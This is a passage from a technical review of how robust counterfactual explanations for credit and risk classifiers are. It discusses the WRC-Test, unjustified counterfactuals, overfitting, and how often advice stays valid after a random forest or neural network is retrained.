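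Xu and Wu tried their algorithm on four datasets: HELOC (loan defaults), German Credit (credit risk), Adult (whether someone earns over $50,000 a year) and COMPAS. For each dataset, they trained one three-layer neural network with an accuracy above 70 per cent and picked 100 people at random from the test set. They searched for counterfactuals with two existing methods, DiCE and Proto-CF. DiCE minimises a distance that treats numerical and categorical features separately, and Proto-CF adds a term that pulls the counterfactual towards typical members of the desired class. The table gives averages before and after adding the WRC-Test. Cost is the distance between the original person and the counterfactual, and distances are sums of absolute differences (l1).

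| Dataset | DiCE: WRC | DiCE: cost | DiCE: τ | Proto-CF: WRC | Proto-CF: cost | Proto-CF: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 2.73 → 1.37 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 1.8 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.05 |
| German Credit | 1.35 → 0.92 | 1.28 → 1.37 | 1.1 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 2.71 → 1.67 | 0.32 → 0.37 | 2.0 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 3.29 → 1.17 | 1.48 → 1.42 | 1.3 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.06 |

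WRC fell in all eight comparisons, usually for a small increase in cost. But the algorithm returns a counterfactual only once its score is at most τ, so the average should fall even if the explanations became no more reliable in any other sense. Other measures give some independent support. On HELOC, the share of DiCE's counterfactuals that resembled real data rose from 91 to 94 per cent, judging by their average score on a standard outlier test. The share that changed the network's decision rose from 85 to 91 per cent, although on German Credit it fell from 97 to 94. Each dataset had 100 people, so these changes involve only a few individuals.

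None of these figures involves a second training run. Xu and Wu report a "validity" column, as Hamman and colleagues do, but the word means different things in the two papers. Hamman and colleagues trained 50 new networks and counted how many counterfactuals the new networks approved. Xu and Wu checked each counterfactual against the network that produced it, so their results contain no estimate of R(x').

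The results depend heavily on the search method. On the same network and the same kind of data, DiCE's WRC is between 17 and 55 times that of Proto-CF. The learning algorithm can't explain this gap, because both methods searched the same trained classifier. The thresholds also differ by method. On HELOC, DiCE passes the test with an average of 1.37, 27 times what Proto-CF scored without any test.

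The rise in DiCE's cost on HELOC supports the same conclusion. Xu and Wu set the radius to 0.00001 times the number of features and allow 30 rounds. HELOC has fewer than 100 features, so the algorithm could move a person by less than 0.03 in total. For an exact search, the distance bound would limit the rise in cost to twice that, or 0.06, but the average rise was 0.10. Either DiCE gives noticeably different answers for almost identical people, or the two averages cover different people because the algorithm found nothing for some of them.

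The WRC-Test may therefore be most useful as a check on the search. With Xu and Wu's choice of weight, φ(t) = 1/(t + 0.000001), every term of the sum is below 1 if the search is exact. A single term above 1 proves that the search missed a nearer counterfactual, or that it was not a search for the nearest one. The sum over k neighbours should therefore be below k. The main text of the paper gives no value for k, so readers can't tell whether DiCE's 2.73 exceeds this limit.

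### The convergence theorem

The learning algorithm plays a larger part in Xu and Wu's theory. Suppose a bank wants to choose the search method with the lowest average WRC, but its classifier keeps changing as its training data grow. The bank would like to know the average WRC for h*, the classifier with the lowest possible error, which it will never see. Xu and Wu ask how large the training sample must be before the average for h_T is close to the average for h*.

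They use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks for a small error with high probability from a training sample of manageable size. The gap between the error rates of h_T and h* on new cases is the excess risk. If the excess risk is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ/4, the theorem gives

| E_x[ WRC_x(C, h_T) ] − E_x[ WRC_x(C, h*) ] | ≤ O( ε^(κγ/(γ + l)) )

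with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The symbol O hides a constant factor. There are l + 1 features, γ measures the smoothness of the decision boundary, and κ reflects how noisy the labels are. It follows that if an algorithm can learn such classifiers in the PAC sense, the average WRC also converges. For infinitely smooth boundaries, the bound improves to O( ε^κ · (log 1/ε)^(2l) ).

The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first concerns label noise. Let η(x) be the true probability that a person with features x belongs to the approved class. Few people may have an η(x) close to one half:

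Pr( | η(X) − ½ | ≤ t ) ≤ c · t^α

Xu and Wu print the exponent as −α, which would allow any amount of noise for small t, but the argument works only with α. The other assumption is that the boundary is the graph of one smooth function, so whatever an applicant's first l features are, the decision changes at exactly one value of the last feature.

Wang's *Sufficient Conditions for Agnostic Active Learnable* uses the same setting to study algorithms that choose which cases to have labelled, and explains why these assumptions help. Disagreeing with h* adds little risk only for people whose outcome is nearly a coin toss. Low noise means that there are few of them, so a classifier with small excess risk disagrees with h* about few people. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) bounds their share by a constant times ε^(α/(1 + α)). If two smooth boundaries are far apart at one place,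 they are also apart in the area around it, and the two classifiers disagree about many people there. Classifiers that disagree about few people must therefore have boundaries that are close everywhere, so the distances to those boundaries are nearly equal, and so are the values of WRC.

Xu and Wu's main text does not define κ, but this argument suggests κ = α/(1 + α). With α = 1 and γ = 2, the exponent in the theorem is 1/3 for two features and 1/11 for ten. To halve the bound, the bank would have to cut its excess risk by a factor of 8 with two features and 2,048 with ten.

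Requiring a small excess risk excludes a badly overfitted classifier, which makes many avoidable errors on new cases, but it does not exclude a small pocket of approval. A pocket that contains one applicant in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the error rate, yet it may hold the nearest counterfactual for many people around it. The assumption about the boundary rules out such pockets. Xu and Wu list boundaries that are not the graph of a function as an open problem. Wang notes that the results on active learning extend to boundaries made of finitely many functions, one above another, so it may be possible to relax the assumption.

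Even when every assumption holds and WRC converges, the advice can still be unreliable. Suppose the ideal threshold for the bank that looks only at income is £45,000. With a huge training sample, each training run might produce a threshold within £10 of that, so the excess risk is tiny and WRC has converged. But the nearest counterfactual lies exactly on today's threshold, and the next run's threshold is as likely to be higher as lower. An applicant who does exactly what the bank advised therefore has an even chance of refusal after retraining, however large the sample.

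Part of the proof is more useful to this applicant than the theorem. If every training run produces a boundary within a distance g of the ideal one, any two runs differ by at most 2g, so advice that goes slightly more than 2g past today's boundary will still work after retraining. For this bank, asking for an extra £21 would be enough. The theory of the learning algorithm gives information about R(x') here only because the advice includes this margin, which neither WRC nor the WRC-Test provides.

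### From one classifier to many

Two months after their WRC paper, Xu and Wu (2024) turned to changes in the classifier itself in *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They do not use WRC there, and they cite the earlier paper once, for the general point that counterfactual methods lack robustness. They start from the guarantee of Hamman and colleagues but drop the condition that scores stay the same on average at every point. Instead, they require the typical difference between the old and new scores, measured across the whole population, to have an average of at most δ. They also assume that this difference rarely strays far from its average, and they keep the limit on how fast a score can change.

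In return, the old scores around x' have to exceed the approval threshold by an additional margin of roughly δ · c, where c measures how unusual the sampled neighbourhood is. The factor c is needed because δ is averaged over the whole population, and the models may differ more in the sampled neighbourhood. If the points are sampled from a region containing a share p of the population, and follow the population's distribution within it, c is 1/√p. For a region with 1 per cent of the population, c is 10, so a typical difference of 0.02 between the models requires a margin of about 0.2.

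The paper applies the result to a bank that replaces r of its n training examples and retrains from the same initial weights, using gradient descent on a convex loss. A training step on an unchanged example never moves the original and retrained weights further apart. Each replaced example can separate them by at most a fixed multiple of the step size. The difference between the final scores is therefore at most proportional to the sum of the last r step sizes. This bound covers a change in the training sample, but usually not a new random seed, because that would usually change the initial weights too. The paper has no experiments.

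A more recent method considers many classifiers at once. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for counterfactuals that every nearly optimal classifier would approve, meaning every classifier whose training loss is within ε of the minimum. For a linear classifier with weights θ, they approximate this collection by an ellipsoid and show that all its members approve x' if

θ·x' − √( 2ε · x'ᵀ H⁻¹ x' ) ≥ t

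The first term is the current score, and t is the required score. The square root is the largest drop in score that any classifier in the ellipsoid could cause. The matrix H describes how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change, so the drop is small in directions where the data tightly constrain the weights.

Turbal and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, the counterfactual never moves further than the input does, so ElliCE passes the ordinary input test as well. But the proof still holds when ε = 0, where the method returns the nearest counterfactual and does not protect the applicant against any other classifier. The input test therefore gives the same result at every level of protection.

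ElliCE also has limitations. Its ellipsoid depends on one training sample, so if all the nearly optimal classifiers fit the same chance pattern in that sample, the method will treat the pattern as reliable. For neural networks, it varies only the last layer of weights.

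## Evidence from single trained models on overfitting and artifacts

A single wrong label in the training data can create a chance pattern of this kind. Suppose applicants differ in only one feature, x, and the true rule approves anyone with x ≥ 1. A past applicant at 0.42 had a loan that went badly, but a clerk recorded it as a success. A flexible classifier fits this case along with all the others, so it approves everyone from 0.40 to 0.44 as well as everyone from 1 upwards. When an applicant at 0.30 asks what would have changed the decision, the bank answers that an x of 0.40 would have.

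This advice gets a perfect score on the input test. Moving the applicant by 0.05 in either direction leaves the nearest counterfactual at exactly 0.40, so the average movement and the worst-case ratio are both zero. But if the bank removes the bad label and retrains, the new classifier rejects applicants at 0.40, and the nearest counterfactual becomes 1.0. The applicant then has to change by 0.70 instead of 0.10.

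The pocket also produces misleading advice for applicants far from it. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, only 4 per cent of applicants fall inside the pocket, but it contains the nearest counterfactual for 71 per cent of those the classifier refuses (all those below 0.72). An applicant at 0.60 would be advised to lower x to 0.44, which means earning less if x measures income.

The classifier alone doesn't show that the pocket is a mistake, but an auditor who also has the training data can at least ask what evidence it contained for approving people there.

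### Counterfactuals with no training case behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, turned this question into a test. They call a counterfactual x' justified if a continuous path leads from it to a training case a that the classifier gets right, and the classifier gives the same decision all the way along. If q(t) is the path, with q(0) = a and q(1) = x', the condition is

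h(q(t)) = h(x') for every t between 0 and 1

A counterfactual is unjustified if it lies in a region that the classifier assigns to a class but that contains no correctly classified example of that class. Laugel and colleagues object to drawing explanations from such regions, though not to the regions in general, since a classifier has to make some decision about people unlike those in its data. If an explanation of a diagnosis had no basis in existing medical cases, it would be of little use to a physician and might be dangerous.

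Nobody can check every point on a path, so in practice they replace it with a chain of points, each less than ε from the next, that all receive the same decision. Their Local Risk Assessment then looks for unjustified counterfactuals around a person x:

1. Find a₀, the nearest training case from the other class that the classifier gets right. Draw many random points from the ball around x that reaches as far as a₀.
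2. Keep the points that receive the same decision as a₀ and link any two that are less than ε apart. Every point that a chain of links joins to a₀ is justified.
3. If some clusters of points remain unlinked, draw more points from the shell between a₀ and the next-nearest such training case, a₁. The new points may link a cluster to a training case outside the original ball.
4. Continue outwards until every cluster either has a link to a training case or has stopped growing. The ones that stopped growing are unjustified.

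ε is the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. A sparse sample can miss a small pocket. In one illustration on artificial data, a random forest of three trees classified about 98 per cent of test cases correctly but had a square pocket containing no training case of the class it predicted there.

For the main experiment, Laugel and colleagues trained random forests of 200 trees on four datasets. They also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on one of them, the Boston house prices dataset. They count a test case as at risk if its ball contains any unjustified counterfactuals.

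They then tested three search methods in the places where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres looks for the closest counterfactual, HCLS for the most confidently classified one within a maximum distance, and LORE for one that changes few features. The last three columns give the share of each method's counterfactuals that were justified.

| Dataset and classifier | Cases at risk | Average unjustified share | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
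|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

(The average for iris is probably a fraction that should read 5 per cent. With an average of 0.05 per cent, it is hard to see how any iris cases could have reached the 25 per cent needed for the second test.)

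Between 29 and 81 per cent of cases were at risk, but this figure overstates how often people would receive bad advice. A case counts as at risk if there is even one unjustified point anywhere in the ball, even if no search would ever return that point. Cases far from the boundary also have larger balls and so more room for pockets, as Laugel and colleagues point out. On the recidivism data, where 81 per cent of cases were at risk, at least 94 per cent of the counterfactuals each method produced in the riskier places were justified. The worst result was 63 per cent on iris, where more than a third of the counterfactuals in those places were not supported by any training case.

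HCLS and LORE did at least as well as Growing Spheres on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods accept counterfactuals further from the person, which are more likely to lie beyond the pockets. A related study, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, also found that explanations that are less local reduce the risk, and that a classifier's vulnerability depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In the table, for example, the support vector machine had less than half as many cases at risk as the random forest on the same house price data.

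In a short workshop paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues deliberately produced such pockets by training a support vector machine on a two-feature version of the iris data with the setting C raised to 50. Of the resulting counterfactuals, 17.8 per cent had no link to a training case. Accuracy on test data was 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent at the default settings. The paper describes this setting as strong regularisation, but in scikit-learn, the library whose default settings they use elsewhere in the paper, a high C weakens regularisation and lets the classifier fit its training data more closely. Overfitting therefore seems to have created unjustified regions in this case.

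### Why justification can miss overfitting

Overfitting and artifacts don't always occur together. Laugel and colleagues note that two common kinds of classifier can't have unjustified counterfactuals, whatever the data. One is logistic regression, because its boundary is flat and a straight line can join any approved point to any approved training case without crossing it.

The other is the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the decision recorded for the most similar training case. That case remains the most similar at every point on a straight line from the person to it, so the decision doesn't change along the line. The classifier also gets every training case right, barring duplicates with different labels, because each case is its own nearest neighbour. But it memorises its training data, including every error, while logistic regression on a few features is too rigid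 to do so. Both receive a perfect score, and Laugel and colleagues conclude that the link between justification and overfitting needs more study.

A point is "correctly predicted" if the classifier's decision matches its label in the data. The mislabelled applicant at 0.42 meets this definition because its label is "approve" and the classifier approves it. The classifier also approves every point between 0.40 and 0.42, so the advice to reach 0.40 counts as justified by the same record that caused the mistake.

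Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* has the same weakness. It searches only the regions of a forest that contain actual data points. This makes the search much faster and excludes empty pockets, but it doesn't exclude the pocket at 0.42, because that pocket contains data.

Measuring the distance to the data doesn't help either, at least in the form that the workshop paper by Laugel and colleagues proposes. Their proximity score divides the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of the same class by the distance from that case to the next one. A low score is meant to show that the counterfactual resembles real data. For the advice to reach 0.40, the nearest such case is 0.02 away and the next approved case is at least 0.58 beyond that, so the score is at most about 0.03. The score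 is this low because the nearest case, which is mislabelled, is so far from the other approved cases.

The pocket contains only one case. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measure support by the distance from a point to the k-th nearest example of the desired class, with k = 20 in most of their experiments. They then separate decision changes that end close to enough of these examples from those that do not. At 0.40, the nearest approved case is 0.02 away but the twentieth is at least 0.60 away, so any reasonable threshold would flag the advice. But a small group of genuine approvals, say 15 people with an unusual but sound kind of income, would look just as poorly supported.

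An auditor could also keep Laugel and colleagues' test but look for the justifying case among people the bank left out of the training data. The true rule refuses everyone near 0.42, so a held-out case would justify the pocket only if it were also mislabeled. This version needs a lot of held-out data, because a correct region with few people in it could fail for lack of cases.

### The chance that a random change reverses the decision

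Another approach is to measure how close the training cases lie to the decision boundary. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, expect an overfitted classifier's boundary to wind between individual training cases, so that the cases lie closer to it on average. They define the ε-valid counterfactual probability of x as the probability that a random change to x of size at most ε reverses the decision.

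Let γ be the distance from x to the boundary, which is what Xu and Wu call explanatory strength. Changes smaller than γ can't reverse anything, so the definition draws only from the shell between γ and ε. For a linear classifier with n features and uniform random changes, the boundary cuts a cap off the ball of radius ε, and the probability is the volume of the cap divided by the volume of the shell:

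p = ½ · εⁿ / (εⁿ − γⁿ) · I( 1 − (γ/ε)²; (n + 1)/2, ½ )

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that gives the volume of such caps. As γ approaches zero, p approaches one half, because a flat boundary through the centre of a ball divides it equally. With nine features, p is about 0.38 when the boundary is a tenth of the radius away and about 0.05 when it is half the radius away. With two features, the latter figure is 0.26. Values of p are therefore comparable only between classifiers with the same features and the same ε.

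In their experiments, Veglianti and colleagues sample from the whole ball instead of the shell. This lowers the probability, but with nine features the difference is tiny unless the boundary lies near the edge of the ball.

Unlike justification, this measure responds to the mislabelled applicant. For the training case at 0.42 and changes of up to 0.1, the whole-ball probability is 0.80, since the pocket takes up a fifth of the interval from 0.32 to 0.52. A flat boundary could never produce a value above one half. Removing the bad label reduces the probability at 0.42 to zero. But a high value doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Someone at 0.99 has a probability of 0.45 even under the true rule, because they are close to approval. This is why Veglianti and colleagues average over the whole training set and compare classifiers with each other.

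The experiments used two datasets: Water Potability, which has nine features for predicting whether water is safe to drink, and Air Quality, which has 14. The classifiers trained on the water data were a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. To make it overfit, the logistic regression was given all products of the original features up to the sixth degree, 5,005 features in total. During 6,000 passes through the data, training accuracy rose in both classifiers, the average distance to the boundary fell, and the average counterfactual probability rose.

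They then trained two larger networks on each dataset, one of them with dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training (half of them at a time in this case). They estimated the counterfactual probability from 1,000 random changes per training case, with ε at 1.5 for the water data and 0.373 for the air data. The probability increased with training accuracy in all four networks. Dropout slowed the increase, and the probability was consistently higher without it.

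These graphs are weak evidence because they use training accuracy as a stand-in for overfitting. A network that starts by giving everyone the same decision has a counterfactual probability of zero. As it learns the real boundary, its training accuracy and counterfactual probability both rise, and this would happen even if it never fitted noise in the data. Veglianti and colleagues don't plot the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, which would be a more direct sign of overfitting. The dropout comparison is more convincing because it compares networks with similar training accuracy, but it uses only one pair of networks per dataset.

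*Generalizability through Explainability* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, provides better evidence. It followed a network training on the water data and plotted the average distance to its counterfactuals alongside its loss on test data, a measure of error that takes confidence into account. When the test loss began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting, the distance began to shrink. This is what we would expect if overfitting brings counterfactuals closer, although the result again comes from a single network.

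### Training against close counterfactuals

If overfitting moves counterfactuals closer, then pushing them away during training might reduce overfitting. Giorgi and colleagues tried this with a penalty they call CF-Reg. Training minimises

(average error on the training cases) − α · (average distance from each case to its counterfactual)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The search for counterfactuals has to run again and again as the weights change, so it must be fast. They use the method of Wachter and colleagues, which has an exact formula for linear classifiers, and treat a neural network as if it were linear around each training case.

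The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five random initialisations. The usual alternatives are dropout and penalties on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). Phoneme is a dataset of speech sounds, and the image task uses two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| Classifier and dataset | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Dropout | CF-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
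| Logistic regression, water | 65.95% | 67.29% | 67.56% | – | 69.18% |
| Neural network, water | 67.56% | 67.90% | 67.90% | 67.50% | 68.02% |
| Logistic regression, Phoneme | 81.48% | 80.41% | 78.35% | – | 80.98% |
| Neural network, Phoneme | 86.77% | 83.74% | 86.73% | 86.72% | 87.18% |
| Image network, CIFAR-10 | 66.70% | 62.29% | 73.48% | – | 74.27% |

CF-Reg came first in four of the five rows, but only the first row shows a clear advantage, with a lead of 1.6 percentage points over the next-best method and standard deviations below 0.5. Its lead was 0.12 points for the neural network on the water data, with a standard deviation of 0.46, and 0.79 points on the images, with a standard deviation of 5.7. For logistic regression on Phoneme, training without a penalty worked best, which suggests that this classifier wasn't overfitting much. CF-Reg's penalty added little training time for the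 smaller models, but increased the image network's from 370 to 1,288 seconds.

The linear approximation also limits what CF-Reg can do about pockets. The approximation uses the slope of the score at each training case, and the slope at 0.30 may not reflect that the classifier changes its decision between 0.40 and 0.44. The penalty is more likely to act on a boundary that passes close to many cases than on a small pocket some distance away.

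Pushing counterfactuals further away also does not ensure that they are plausible. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) instead compare the counterfactuals found during training with real members of the desired class and penalise the difference. They report that this made counterfactuals up to 90 per cent less implausible. One mislabelled case among thousands would have little influence on this comparison, because training draws the real members at random. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn against judging a classifier by its best explanations, since a careful search can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that has many implausible ones.

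### When recourse looks cheap

In their workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual's distance from the person the main measure of its quality. Overfitting can improve this measure. In the example with the mislabelled applicant, with x uniform between 0 and 1, the average refused person is 0.50 from approval under the true rule. The pocket reduces this to 0.17. A bank that compared the two classifiers by average distance to approval would choose the faulty one, and could truthfully tell its customers that approval had become three times easier to reach. An applicant who acted on this would reach 0.40 but still be a bad risk under the true rule, whatever the current classifier decides.

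This is also a reason to be careful with the "trade-off" in the title of Veglianti and colleagues' paper. They report that poor generalisation makes counterfactuals easier to find, and describe this as a tension between generalisation and explainability. But they deliberately leave aside whether the counterfactuals are realistic. If the additional ones lie mostly in pockets and creases of the decision boundary, overfitting does not make the classifier more explainable, and there is little trade-off.

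A short distance to a counterfactual also does not prove that a classifier is overfitted. Gemou and colleagues show that this distance can vary a great deal between classifiers of almost equal accuracy. They used large pretrained networks, called encoders, to convert images, texts and chest X-rays into lists of numbers. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder, then moved each item's numbers in small steps, within a fixed radius, to see whether the decision would change.

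For handwritten digits, the two encoders with the closest accuracies were only 1 percentage point apart, but their search success rates differed by 65 points. For film reviews, two encoders with practically the same accuracy differed by 19 points in search success. Some of this difference may arise because each encoder has its own space, and the same radius can be large relative to one space and small relative to another.

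A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the linear classifier. Gemou and colleagues first trained the classifier repeatedly from different random starting weights, and the success rate varied much more than the accuracy did. They then varied the strength of the penalty on the weights, which changed the distance between the boundary and the data. The success rate fell as this distance grew, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. A designer can therefore make recourse look easy or hard by adjusting one setting, without visibly affecting accuracy. Gemou and colleagues consider this a weakness of counterfactuals for auditing models.

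They also tested what predicts whether the search succeeds for an individual item. Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than the classifier's accuracy or loss, and adding the distance to examples of the desired class improved the prediction further. Auditors who report the cost of recourse would do well to report how close those examples are too, because a low cost without examples nearby may only reflect a small, isolated region that the model assigns to the desired class, rather than good news for the applicant.

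### What one training run leaves open

None of these measures gives the probability R(x') that another training run would approve the advice. In the example, R(0.40) depends entirely on how the bank retrains, even though the original classifier, its training data and the advice stay the same. Suppose the learning algorithm creates the pocket whenever the mislabelled case is in its training sample. If the bank keeps the same data and changes only the random seed, every new classifier approves 0.40, and R is 1. If it bootstraps new training sets from its old data, each has about a 63 per cent chance of containing the mislabelled case, so R is about 0.63. If it draws a fresh sample of applicants, another wrong label in the same place is very unlikely, and R is close to zero.

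Unjustified counterfactuals can also be perfectly stable. A support vector machine has a single best solution for a given dataset, so retraining it on the same iris data would reproduce the two empty pockets. The new classifier would still assign the target class to all of the 17.8 per cent of counterfactuals without a supporting training case. As long as the data did not change, these counterfactuals would have a retraining validity of 1 despite being poor explanations.

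Some of this work came close to measuring R(x'). Giorgi and colleagues trained five networks for each entry in their table, and Gemou and colleagues trained many linear classifiers on the same encoder. Both report averages or success rates for each classifier. To estimate how often training runs agree, they would have had to test the counterfactuals from one classifier on the others.

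## Evidence from training the model again

Several groups have estimated R(x') directly by retraining the model many times and counting how many of the new classifiers still assign x' the desired outcome. Their experiments differ mainly in what they change between runs, which ranges from the random seed alone to a sizeable part of the training data.

### Random forests retrained on the same data

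Random forests are the easiest case to analyse because they decide by counting votes. Suppose the training data stay fixed and each tree approves the point x' with probability v. Given the data, the trees are independent of each other, so the number of approvals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Forel and colleagues use this to work out how often a retrained forest would approve x'. For an odd number of trees N, the probability is

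Σ (N choose k) · v^k · (1 − v)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

If v is one half, majorities for approval and refusal are equally likely, so the sum is one half whether there are 11 trees or 11,001.

Nearest counterfactuals tend to lie close to this point of indifference. Virgolin and Fracaros note that an optimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, which in a forest of 101 trees can mean 51 votes to 50. For x' to still be approved after 95 per cent of retrainings, each tree would have to approve it with a probability of about 0.58. The required probability is 0.73 for 11 trees and 0.54 for 401. The margin above 0.5 shrinks as the forest grows but never reaches zero.

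Forel and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. In each round they set five people aside, trained a forest of 100 trees on everyone else, and computed the five people's counterfactuals with an exact search, so that a poor search could not distort the results. They then trained a second forest on the same data and checked whether it also gave the counterfactuals the desired classification. Forty rounds gave 200 counterfactuals per dataset. They repeated the experiment with forests of 400 trees and 20 rounds.

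| Dataset | Features | Continuous features | Still valid, 100 trees | Still valid, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 30 | 0 | 80% | 89% |
| Adult | 11 | 2 | 62% | 59% |
| Students' performance | 30 | 0 | 39% | 53% |
| German Credit | 9 | 1 | 35% | 47% |
| Online news | 47 | 37 | 32% | 49% |
| Credit card default | 14 | 0 | 27% | 39% |
| Spambase | 57 | 57 | 17% | 24% |

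When only the random choices made in training changed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for models with 100 trees remained valid on five of the eight datasets. On Spambase, a dataset about junk email, only 17 per cent did.

Results were much better on COMPAS and Phishing. Forel and colleagues found that validity tends to be high when a few features account for most of the model's prediction, especially if those features are discrete. A discrete feature can only change in whole steps, so a single step often moves the person well past the boundary, leaving an unintended margin.

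### Why validity can fall below one half

The binomial result accounts for a drop in validity to about 50 per cent, but not to 17 per cent. The search probably causes the rest of the drop, because it selects points that the deployed classifier happens to score too high.

Suppose an applicant can obtain approval by raising any one of k features, and that the true requirement is equally demanding for each. Training adds independent noise to each requirement, so the deployed classifier asks too little on some features and too much on others. The search picks the feature with the lowest requirement. After retraining, the requirement on that feature is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the new classifier approves the old advice only if the fresh draw is no higher than the old minimum. There are now k + 1 draws (the k original ones and the fresh one), and each is equally likely to be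 the lowest. The average retraining validity is therefore

1/(k + 1)

With one feature this is one half, as before, but with five it is one sixth. The amount of noise makes no difference. But if the true requirements are far apart compared with the noise, the search picks the same feature almost every time and the result returns to one half.

This may be why larger forests helped only a little. More trees reduce noise, which should weaken the selection effect and raise validity towards 50 per cent, but no further. In all five datasets where validity was below 50 per cent with 100 trees, it rose with 400 trees, to between 24 and 53 per cent. These results fit the explanation only roughly, since 100 counterfactuals per dataset give a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

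Even weak selection can reduce validity this much. In a forest of 100 trees, a validity of 17 per cent corresponds to each tree approving the point with a probability of about 0.45. That gives about 45 expected votes for approval, so five more by chance were enough to turn a probable refusal into an approval.

Forel and colleagues suspect this kind of selection and compare the resulting explanations to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool one particular model. They do not derive the selection, and their theory covers only the 50 per cent result.

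The same effect is well known in other fields as the winner's curse. Whoever picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied it in systems that assign people to treatments or places. They simulated assigning refugees to cities where no assignment could improve on a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignment and to judge it, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent.

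Bastani and colleagues also show that judging the choice with a second model, trained on separate data, doesn't always remove the illusion. If both models are too simple in the same way, or both tend to give cautious estimates where data are scarce, they make the same error. Similarly, retraining can show that a counterfactual held only by chance in one run, but it can't reveal an error that every run repeats.

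### Asking for a larger majority

A forest's variance between runs can be estimated without retraining or access to the training data. Its trees are already repeated draws from the same tree-growing procedure, so their votes at x' estimate v. Forel and colleagues keep the ordinary search but raise the share of votes it requires. For a target of 95 per cent with 101 trees, the search looks for the nearest point that gets at least 59 votes.

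The votes are a biased estimate, though, because the search used those same votes to choose x'. A more cautious version of the method adds a margin for estimation error. If the margin is 1.645 standard errors, as in a 90 per cent confidence interval, the requirement rises from 59 trees to 67. An auditor could avoid the bias by running the search on half of the trees and counting the votes of the other half, which had no influence on the choice.

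The simple version reached its target validity on every dataset except Spambase, where only the cautious version did. Counterfactuals usually moved only slightly further from the person. Forel and colleagues suggest a target of 80 per cent as a reasonable compromise. Results with 400 trees were almost the same.

They also checked whether requiring counterfactuals to be plausible was enough to make them robust, using two standard outlier tests at several levels of strictness. One test made the counterfactuals much more distant without making them robust. The other improved robustness slightly, but at a far greater distance than the voting method needed. RobX, which checks the model's stability around x', also failed on Spambase, the only dataset where they could apply it. Plausible counterfactuals did best in the input tests by Artelt and colleagues, so a method can improve its score on those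 tests without giving people advice that still works after the model is retrained.

Another experiment trained the first forest on 80 per cent of each dataset and the second on all of it. The simple version now met its targets on five of the eight datasets. Its two new failures were on the smallest datasets, students' performance (395 cases) and German Credit (1,000). The cautious version again succeeded on all three datasets where the simple one failed. Forel and colleagues conclude that with a large dataset, the randomness of training matters more than the change in the data. This may not hold for a completely fresh sample, because the second forest's training data included all of the first's.

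There is also a formal guarantee, but it is expensive. It requires every tree to approve x', and it covers only simple trees, such as those with a single split. If there are k continuous features and m discrete ones, a unanimously approved point has a retraining validity of at least 1 − α, except with a probability of

exp[ (2^m · (k + 1) − 1) · (log(1/α) + α) − αN/2 ]

For ten continuous features, 95 per cent validity and a 5 per cent risk of error, this requires about 1,340 trees. Each additional discrete feature roughly doubles that number.

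### Neural networks with a new seed or one case fewer

A single neural network has no separate votes to count, so Black and colleagues retrained theirs. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for everyone in a validation set. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds, and another 100 with the base network's starting weights, each trained without one of the training cases.

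The table gives the share of new networks that rejected the counterfactuals. The first method minimises straight-line distance. The second comes from research on adversarial attacks and widens its search radius step by step until it finds an approval. The third adds a penalty for points unlike the training data, and the fourth searches only among the possible outputs of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reproduce the data. The last column shows the first method after a correction called Stable Neighbor Search. In each pair, the first figure is for training with one case removed and the second is for training with a new seed.

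| Dataset | Minimum distance | Attack method | Data penalty | Autoencoder | Minimum distance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36% / 56% | 28% / 61% | 25% / 40% | 20% / 35% | 0% / 6% |
| Seizure | 64% / 77% | 94% / 94% | 48% / 54% | 16% / 11% | 2% / 13% |
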